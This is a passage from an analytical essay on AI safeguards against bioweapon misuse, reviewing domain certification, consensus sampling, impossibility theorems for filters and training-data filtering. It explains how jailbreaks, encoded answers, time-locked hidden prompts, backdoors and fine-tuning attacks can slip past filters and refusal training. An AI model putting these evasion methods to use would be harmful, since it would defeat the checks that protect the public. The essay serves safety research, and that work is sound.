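The developer needs a limit on the whole class, which includes every wording of the same instructions. If F contains 2⁵⁰⁰ answers like the first one, the total is at most T × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about T × 8 × 10⁻³¹, which easily meets every tolerance in the table above. If F contains 2⁷⁰⁰ of them, the bound is T × 2¹⁰⁰, which again gives no useful limit. For a 200-token answer, 2⁵⁰⁰ wordings correspond to between five and six free choices at each token, and 2⁷⁰⁰ to about eleven. The guarantee can therefore depend on how many ways the same instructions can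 be worded, which is hard to measure.

In general, if G gives forbidden text g bits per token and there are 2^(hN) forbidden answers of length N, then the chance of getting any of them is at most

T × 2^(−(g − k − h)N).

The limit is useful only if g is greater than k + h. It also gets weaker as answers get shorter, which is a problem because a short answer can be valuable, as with the mechanic who lacked only two details. With g = 6 and k = 3, the limit for a 5-token answer is T × 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000 for each attempt if T is 1.

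Short answers are also a problem, because their meaning depends on the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns and a terrible one about showering. G never receives the question, so it cannot tell the two apart. They suggest training L to restate the subject in its answer. This would help with accidents, but a person who deliberately asks a forbidden question already knows the subject and can understand an answer that leaves it out.

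The allowance kN grows with every token, including harmless ones, so the limit on a forbidden passage is weaker inside a long permitted answer than when the passage appears alone. A fixed allowance for the whole answer would avoid this, but it would block long legitimate answers. For example, if L gives each token of a legitimate answer twice the probability that G does, the gap between them is 10 bits after 10 tokens and 200 bits after 200.

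### Could a suitable guide exist?

For biological weapons, G would have to predict permitted biology well and assign very low probability to forbidden biology. The three experiments don't test this, because film reviews are very different from Shakespeare, and geography is very different from medicine. Forbidden and permitted biology overlap so much that a guide that predicts ordinary laboratory prose well will also predict much of a dangerous protocol well, and the gap between g and k could shrink to zero.

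Emde and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A small guide may not distinguish sentences that look alike but mean opposite things, so they think VALID can keep a model off a subject but probably can't make it behave well within one. A larger guide would model biology better, but it might also be better at inferring the missing pieces from its training data, and it would then assign forbidden text a higher probability.

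Building a clean reference model is at least practical. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained one with 1.8 billion parameters on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text, to stop larger models from copying protected books. At each token, their method blends the predictions of the large model and the clean one, and it keeps the result within a fixed distance of the clean model for every prompt. It closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models while staying almost as fluent as the large one. When the large model had 70 billion parameters, the method added only about 10% to the running time. Choosing clean training data is harder for biology, because dangerous text has no label like a licence to show what to leave out.

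Unlike VALID's guide, the clean model in Anchored Decoding receives the prompt. It can therefore judge an answer in context, but its own chance of giving a forbidden answer can change with the prompt. Anchored Decoding mainly measures the budget by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average. Suppose the clean model has a 10⁻¹² chance of giving a forbidden answer and the budget is 10 bits. The average measure would allow the combined system to give one up to about 27% of the time. A stricter measure, which caps the ratio for every single answer as VALID does, would hold the chance to about 10⁻⁹. Anchored Decoding shows that its guarantee extends to the stricter measure, and only that version would be worth having for catastrophic answers.

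This approach is more promising for narrow services. A pharmacy's chatbot could use a guide model trained only on patient leaflets, which would give a weapons protocol a very low probability. A general assistant needs a guide that does the same for all forbidden text but still handles every other subject well, including closely related virology, and nobody has demonstrated one.

### Consensus sampling

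Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the single trusted guide with a panel of models. Some of the models must be safe, but nobody has to know which ones. The developer chooses n models, a number s of them to treat as safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and let it write an answer y to the prompt.
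2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models would give y after the same prompt.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all n.
4. If y is not accepted, start again. After R rounds, abstain.

Suppose a panel has three models and s is 2. On some prompt, one model gives a dangerous answer half the time, while the other two each give it with probability 10⁻¹⁵. The average of the two smallest probabilities is 10⁻¹⁵, and the average of all three is about 1/6. Even when the bad model proposes the answer, the algorithm accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of these averages, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

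Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every prompt, the chance of a forbidden answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The division in step 3 cancels the chance of proposing y, so in each round the algorithm returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This average can't exceed the average probability of y under any particular s models, including the safest ones. Summing this bound over the forbidden answers and the R rounds gives the result.

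The bound holds for any forbidden class F, and the algorithm works without a definition of F. This avoids having to draw the line between permitted and forbidden biology, as long as the safe models are unlikely to cross it.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains from answering. Let Z be the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give that answer. Z measures how much the models agree, and the probability of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, so Z is at least 0.1 and the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. That bound is 35% after 10 rounds and just under 1% after 44, but using 44 rounds also raises the risk limit to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

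But two models rarely put similar probabilities on the same long answer, even if both are harmless and well informed. Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. If the overlap, Z, were one in a billion, the service would need about a billion rounds to answer 63% of the time, and the risk limit would be a billion times looser. The researchers expect better results for short, tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

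Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with real models that generate images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its picture, where it could not be detected from the picture alone. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check because they deliberately kept the unsafe source simple.

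### Attempts to avoid abstaining

A successor called Reliable Consensus Sampling always gives an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes how it keeps a record of the rejected candidates. If all R rounds fail, the algorithm takes the candidates that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support among the n − s models that rate it highest. The limit on risk becomes

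R × μ(F) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(F),

where μ(F) is the average risk of the safest s models and ρ(F) is the chance that this final step returns a forbidden answer. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. But if Z is one in a billion and R is 100, (1 − Z)^R is 0.9999999, and the limit is essentially whatever ρ(F) happens to be. The guarantee is weakest exactly where the original method would have abstained.

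The paper's experiments used simulated unsafe models and counted an answer as safe if it came from a safe model. On average, safe answers rose from 12.6% to 77.4% of requests and abstentions fell from 75.8% to zero, so answers from unsafe models rose from about 12% to about 23%. That may be a worthwhile change for a service that must always reply, but it is a bad one for biological weapons, where declining to answer does far less harm than answering wrongly.

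In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train several models on data from different sources, generate text from the probability that all of the models share at each token, and train a new model on that text. In their tests, this reduced unsafe medical advice that had come from some of the sources and kept the skill the sources had in common.

Working token by token avoids the tiny overlap between long answers but gives up most of the guarantee. At each step, the program must scale up the shared probabilities so they add up to 1. If the models share 90% of their probability at each of 200 tokens, the scaling multiplies the probability of a complete answer by about 1.4 billion. The final training step then produces a new model, and even the weakened limit does not apply to it.

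### When every model fails together

Kalai and colleagues say that consensus sampling is likely to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in several models to defeat the panel. A universal jailbreak can work on many models at once, even if different companies trained them. The bound still holds in that case, but it is R times a high number. The main advantage of VALID's limit is that it doesn't depend on the prompt in this way.

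Models can also fail together without an attack. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. When all four agreed, their answers were 99.5% correct on one set of mathematics problems, but only 77% and 70% correct on two hard tests of broader knowledge. This evidence is indirect, because the errors were mistakes, not dangerous answers. The sensitive BioTIER theme on which most models refused nothing is a closer parallel, since averaging over models like those would give no protection there.

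Setting s = 1 would help because the limit would then be R times the risk of the safest model. One model that lacked the forbidden knowledge would protect the whole panel, even against a jailbreak that worked on all the others. That model would also have to agree with the others often enough on legitimate questions, because with s = 1 disagreement from any one model can make the service abstain. Much like VALID, the panel would therefore need a model with a good knowledge of ordinary biology but none of how to make a weapon.

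## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Domain certification and consensus sampling come with proofs that cover every prompt, but other theorems from the same few years seem to show that no such protection can exist. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) introduced one of these theorems by concluding that filtered chatbots "can never be completely safe". Correct proofs can't contradict each other, so the two sets of results must rest on different assumptions, and a developer needs to know which assumptions fit their own system.

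### Answers that are programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models write programs, so Rice's theorem would apply to a filter that tried to separate all the harmful programs from all the harmless ones.

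To see why, suppose a perfect filter exists. Take any program A, and write a new program that runs A and, if A stops, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when A stops. The filter's verdict would therefore show whether A stops, and Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

Amer and colleagues showed that, if a model can produce every possible text, a filter can block all the forbidden texts and no permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If there is no such algorithm, every filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

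The theorem still allows a worst-case guarantee, which only requires blocking every forbidden text. A filter that blocks everything does that. The theorem rules out doing it with no false positives, but the infinitely many texts that the filter wrongly blocks may be ones that nobody would ever want. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as the developer likes. The filter passes a finite list of permitted texts and blocks everything else.

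The theorem also doesn't apply to a model whose answers have a maximum length. Only finitely many texts fit within the limit, so a table with the correct verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. The table would be far too large to build, but the theorem concerns only what is logically possible.

The connection to biology is weak too. Rice's theorem is about machines that can follow any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues extend it to instructions for a reader with the same abilities, but they caution that it covers a real person only if that person follows instructions this way. Nobody working in a laboratory does, so the extension doesn't apply to them.

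### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem, which does cover answers of limited length. It concerns a filter that sees only the model's output, and it has two assumptions:

- The model can follow an instruction to re-encode its answer using any reversible transformation.
- A re-encoded answer is as forbidden as the original if the user can reverse the transformation.

The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. Under these conditions, it has to permit every text or none.

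To prove this, suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any group of permitted texts and an equally large group of forbidden ones, a bijection (a one-to-one matching) pairs each forbidden text with a permitted one. Any permitted text in the group could therefore be an encoded version of its forbidden partner, and the user may know how to decode it. An encoded forbidden text counts as forbidden, so the filter should have blocked it, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted. The groups can be as small as one text each, so the argument applies to every permitted text.

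Two people can defeat an eavesdropper in the same way by agreeing that "the soup is ready" means "the money is in the bag." An eavesdropper who hears only the sentence about soup can't object to it without objecting to every mention of soup.

The proof is sound, but a real attacker would struggle to use the matching it relies on. An attacker would already need a particular forbidden answer to write a rule that turns it into a soup recipe, so the model would add nothing. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would usually need a general transformation, chosen without knowing the answer. Simple general transformations tend to produce gibberish, which a filter could refuse as unreadable.

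The researchers also note that models in 2023 often made mistakes when following complicated instructions, although they expected tools for running code to fix this. Current models have such tools, so developers can no longer rely on that weakness. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover filters that check the model's internal activity, or filters that check the prompt and output together, which may be able to detect the instruction to re-encode the output.

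Amer and colleagues explain why this result is compatible with their perfect filter for answers of limited length. They forbid a fixed set of texts, whereas Glukhov and colleagues define what is forbidden by what the reader can decode. A coded answer falls outside the fixed set, so a filter can be perfect under the first definition and still let an attacker get help.

Domain certification does not cover coded answers, because a harmless-looking text that stands for a forbidden one is outside its forbidden class. Consensus sampling can cover them, because its proof holds for each prompt separately, so the forbidden class can include the coded answers to that prompt. This works only if the safe models on the panel are also unlikely to give those answers.

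### Prompts that contain a puzzle

The theorem that Quanta Magazine reported uses time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. In the best-known version, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, the key to the lock is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. The number n is the product of two large primes, p and q. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The person who makes the puzzle knows p and q and can use a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves 4, and 2⁴ = 16 is the same answer that the ten squarings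 give. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long. A puzzle that Rivest published in 1999 needs about 80 trillion squarings.

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles can't be solved faster than intended, so their existence is an assumption. Quantum computers could break the 1996 version, but cryptographers have since built others on problems they expect to resist quantum computers.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used these puzzles to prove a limit on filters that screen prompts. They presented a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), at the machine learning conference ICLR. The theorem states that for any source producing a wide variety of innocent prompts, there is a model M′ and a way of producing harmful prompts for M′ that no filter running much faster than M′ can distinguish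 from the innocent ones.

The proof depends on the random numbers a program uses to choose words when it writes text. A locked message can look exactly like random numbers to anyone without the time to open it. If the program uses a locked message in place of those numbers when it writes a prompt, the prompt reads like an innocent one. Ball and colleagues design M′ to recover the locked message from the wording, open it and answer the question inside. The filter doesn't have time to open the message, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

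The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't describe every deployed model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that M′ may behave in a contrived way, and they defend the theorem's relevance in two ways. First, an outside auditor can't see how a company's model works and so needs a filter that is reliable for every model, and a single counterexample shows that no such filter exists. Second, contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, attackers used a flaw once considered a theoretical curiosity to steal over $60 million through the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

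These are good reasons for an auditor to be cautious. For a developer who has trained a model and can inspect it, the theorem leaves open whether a fast filter can protect that particular model. But the developer couldn't rule out a hidden mode like the one in M′ just by trying ordinary prompts, since innocent prompts almost never trigger it.

In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter more powerful than the model can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. This is relevant if someone has sabotaged the model, but in an ordinary jailbreak the attacker and the model share no key.

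Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters also holds when the filter has more computing power than the model. They construct a model that locks harmful content inside its outputs, so that no efficient filter can tell them from safe ones. Unlocking the content takes far longer than the filter can run, but an output still counts as harmful if someone could eventually unlock it. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Plain instructions for making a weapon should be easier to recognise, at least for an expert, though BioTIER found plenty of biology on which developers' models disagree. An attacker might spend days unlocking an answer that a filter had to judge in a second, but the model would first have to produce a locked answer.

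Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires about as much computing power as the model itself, along with access to its internals. Their theorems support this as a minimum for a filter that has to work on every model, but don't prove that it would be enough. A filter as powerful as the model also has to be trustworthy, as they point out in the 2025 version, so it would itself need to be aligned.

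The theorems are about filters that see only text. They don't cover consensus sampling, because it also uses the models' probabilities. Quanta Magazine therefore went beyond the theorems when it ended its report by suggesting that there will always be a way past a developer's defenses.

### Behaviour that training only makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself, without a filter around it. They treat it as a mixture of two imaginary authors:

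P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ behaves badly after any prompt, P₊ behaves better, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Training the model to refuse makes α small. Wolf and colleagues also assume that a sentence generated by P₋ is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose natural logarithm is greater than some number β.

They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and suppose that the bad author's average score is never above some negative number γ. They then prove that there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and that its length in sentences is

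(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The idea is that a model predicts text like a reader guessing which of the two authors wrote the page so far. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad author are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

If s is typical of the bad author, each sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β or more. Training sets α once, but the prompt can keep growing, so a long enough prompt will outweigh α.

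From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30, which puts α between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³, and that β is between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives these lengths:

| Starting weight α | Sentences needed if β = 5 | Sentences needed if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 15.0 | 3.8 |

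Making the bad author a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half to the prompt needed to bring out the bad behaviour. The theorem's most useful lesson for developers is that behaviour which almost never appears in ordinary use can still be easy to bring out.

Some common precautions only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well before every conversation, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's refusals shift the odds back towards the good author, so the attacker has to write more. If the system draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs a further ln(n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 when n is 1,000 and β is 5. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could serve as a safeguard in theory. A limit of six or seven sentences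 would also stop people from pasting in a page of text.

The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. Nobody can separate a real model into the theorem's two components, so Wolf and colleagues trained another model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. They tested agreeableness and hostility to immigration. These are attitudes, which a few sentences can easily bring out, whereas giving dangerous biological information also requires knowledge.

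The abstract of the paper applies the result to any behaviour that has some probability of appearing, but the theorem also assumes that the model contains an author who reliably behaves badly. Without that assumption, the result would seem to cover every ordinary model, because softmax gives every text some probability. A program that picks every token uniformly at random doesn't meet the assumption. It could produce a complete weapons protocol by luck, but no prompt would make this more likely. Similarly, a model that never learned how to make a weapon has no author who can reliably give correct instructions. A prompt can change which author the model imitates, but it can only add knowledge that the attacker already put in it.

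### Two later attempts to go further

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider a model trained to make harmful answers rarer but not impossible, and a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. They argue that some harmful answers will always get through. This is true if the filter must return one of the answers it has sampled, since all of them could be harmful, but the chance of that may be negligible. If 1% of the answers to a prompt are harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly, it fails only when every sample is harmful, which has a probability of 10⁻³² for 16 independent samples. If the same filter could also refuse to answer, no harmful answers would get through.

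In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, one filter reduced the rate of harmful answers from Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The rate stayed above zero for every model they tested. However, the filter chose answers by looking for keywords, and the researchers also used keywords to judge which answers were harmful. The results are therefore evidence about weak filters, and the researchers say they aren't claiming alignment is impossible.

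*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The proof doesn't establish this. In Vassilev's argument, a guardrail can't verify the truth that every program that prints a certain prompt is longer than some number n. That truth is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and a filter doesn't need it. For example, if a policy forbids all prompts that contain the word "anthrax", a filter can catch every one of these infinitely many prompts by searching for the word. Vassilev also extends the claim to models with a limit on prompt length, but a finite table could in principle hold the right verdict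 for each possible prompt, as with answers of limited length.

NIST's practical advice is sound even without the proof. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover from failures. The aim is to ensure that finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have, which is the "prohibitive cost" meaning of "unable".

### What the theorems leave open

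The output theorem of Glukhov and colleagues does not cover a filter that sees the prompt, the answer and the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues recommend access to the model's internals, and some developers already use classifiers that read its internal activity. But nobody has proved that a filter with this access catches everything, and Glukhov and colleagues expect such a guarantee to be hard to establish.

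A fixed list of approved answers does allow a guarantee, because people can check every item before the service opens. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant that chooses from a set of checked templates. Re-encoding a forbidden answer is unlikely to get it past such a list. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so if the list has a million entries of that length, a forbidden answer scrambled at random has a chance of about 10⁻⁹⁹⁴ of matching one. The choice of entry can still convey up to about 20 bits of information per request, and someone could combine the information from many requests. The main drawback is reduced usefulness, since a model limited to a list is close to a lookup table, which may be acceptable for a narrow service but wouldn't be for a research assistant.

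Developers can also restrict sensitive answers to people they have checked. The theorems concern attackers who are free to send prompts, and this restriction leaves fewer of them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this approach and argue that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often manage risks they can't eliminate.

A guarantee can also set a minimum amount of work for an attack or a maximum rate of failure. A proof that a dangerous prompt exists doesn't by itself show how much work it takes to find one. But a tolerable failure rate has to account for attackers, as Amer and colleagues show with a simple bound. If a fraction a of requests come from attackers, each succeeds with probability b, and each success does at least L of damage, then the expected damage per request is at least a × b × L. For example, if a service gets a billion requests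 a day, one in a million is an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed, it will give out ten forbidden answers a day on average.

Finally, a model may lack the dangerous knowledge altogether. All the attacks in these theorems need a model that can produce the forbidden answer once the attacker gets past its defences. If the knowledge isn't in the weights and the model can't look it up, neither a hidden question nor a long prompt can extract it. The theorems don't show whether a model can learn ordinary biology well and still be unable to work out the missing knowledge.

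## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during training

Data filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before training. If it works, no prompt can make the model reveal the information, because the model never learned it. With refusal training, an attacker needs only one prompt that the developer failed to anticipate. Filtering is also the most direct way to build a model that would protect a consensus-sampling panel, one that knows ordinary biology but not how to make a weapon.

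Testing filtering properly means training large models from scratch, which is expensive. By 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran such a test themselves and published everything except the removed text. They presented the results at the ICLR conference in 2026.

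### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, identical except for what they read. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a general collection of web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. The filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage.
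2. A classifier. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the remaining documents. The program removed those that scored above a threshold.

The second stage is needed because keywords also flag documents that are no use to an attacker, such as a leaflet that mentions pathogens while advising people to cover their coughs. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

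The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

Both versions deliberately removed too much, but some dangerous documents probably still got through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At those rates, a filter applied to a collection containing a million hazardous documents would miss 20,000 of them and wrongly remove over 1.2 million others.

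### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Experts wrote the questions as a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore made two stricter tests:

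- The first kept 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone.
- The second used 1,076 questions and never showed the model the options together. The researchers compared how probable the model found each answer on its own.

On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous text and preserve it on ordinary text. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

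Neither method was clearly better at this stage. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on questions without answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues also tried two kinds of attack through the prompt. Filtering resisted one kind better, and circuit breaking resisted the other better. Models with both protections did best across the whole set of attacks.

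The researchers tested common sense, reading comprehension and a wide range of academic subjects, and found that filtering caused no overall loss outside biology. However, they aimed only for a baseline model that got about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a model from acquiring a fairly weak grasp of the subject, but not what happens to a model that would otherwise have been an expert.

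### Training the knowledge back in

Filtering had a much clearer advantage against tampering, which means changing a model's weights to restore removed knowledge or undo refusals. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the 24,453 threat-related documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one on the tests of threat-related knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

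In a second experiment that helps explain the difference, the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, because the dangerous knowledge was still in the weights and almost any change to them could uncover it. The filtered models' scores didn't change, because those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

The protection this gives depends on the attacker. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous documents should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in.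 This argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for a well-funded team with its own experts. The researchers also point out that their test covers only the attacks they tried, and that others might do better.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This mostly failed, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text full of biological vocabulary helped the models guess, even though it was false.

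Filtering also works better for some problems than for others. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text from training data could make a model easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost anything it reads, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. If so, information about biological weapons is one of the better targets for filtering.

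### When the prompt supplies what is missing

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the summary and trivial for one who had. In the closed-book version of the test, the model being tested saw only the question, while in the open-book version the prompt also included the summary.

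Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking helped, because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text even when the text comes from the prompt. Models with both protections often failed to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it. But none of the models, whatever their protections, withstood an attack that combined further training with an open-book prompt.

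Filtering training data can't provide a worst-case guarantee by itself, because the guarantee would have to cover prompts that contain the forbidden information. Some of these prompts are harmless in practice, since an attacker who pastes in complete instructions and asks the model to repeat them gains nothing.

The serious case is an attacker who has the right documents but can't use them. Even if its training data left out dangerous material, a model that knows ordinary biology could explain a technical paper to this attacker, combine it with other papers and suggest why an experiment had failed. The open-book test covers only the simplest version of this kind of help, since each answer was in the summary.

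Search tools make the problem worse, because a model that can search the web can find the missing documents and add them to its own prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. This is true of finding a document but less so of understanding it, because, as Anthropic points out, a model can help someone who gets stuck.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers has more control, since it can decide what the search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of the weakness by filtering the model for everyone and keeping the sensitive documents in a separate library, which the model could consult only when a trusted user was asking.

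### Gathering the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering depends on labels, and the model learns from each dangerous document that the filter misses. An alternative called localisation lets the model learn from dangerous documents but confines what it learns from them to a small part of the weights, which the developer deletes afterwards.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts the text better. Masking sets some of these changes to zero. Before training starts, the developer reserves a removable part in every layer of the model and sorts the training text into three groups:

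| Label on the text | Removable part during reading | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Switched on | Removable part only |
| Safe | Switched off | Main part only |
| Uncertain | Switched on | Both parts |

Training on dangerous text changes only the removable part of the model, so that part stores the dangerous knowledge. Training on safe text teaches the main part to work without the removable part. When training ends, the developer sets every weight in the removable part to zero.

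This method improves on filtering in how it handles the uncertain group. Once the removable part has begun to specialise in a subject, the model mostly uses that part to predict text on the subject. Training on an unlabelled document about the same subject then mostly changes the removable part, even though the main part can also change. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients.

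Researchers tested how well the method copes with missing labels by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part of the model, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which means about 0.7% of the unlabelled information had leaked into the main part. Under filtering, the model would have learned Spanish from all of the unlabelled text. Smaller models leaked more, but in the largest model tested for leakage, with 64 million parameters, the rate stayed at or below about 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

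In a second experiment, closer to the real problem, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their masking method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the model trained with masking had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Masking required about 5% to 6% more computing power for the same general performance.

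The researchers then measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost knowledge. The masked model needed 92 million tokens, the same as the strictly filtered one, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge after training, needed 13 million. So masking was about as hard to reverse as filtering, and it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter.

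These models were very small, and removing all of biology is easier than removing only the dangerous part of virology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) went somewhat further. It gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, so that a developer could switch each one on only for approved users. This took one training run, whereas filtering would have needed five to produce the same range of models.

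Roland and colleagues also tested an 800-million-parameter model with half of its training data unlabeled. With the modules for the unwanted subjects switched off, it predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. The 60% is high partly because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowing English and the conventions of scientific writing. The researchers warn that if dangerous and useful abilities overlap too much, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would undo the separation.

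### Moving knowledge into removable experts

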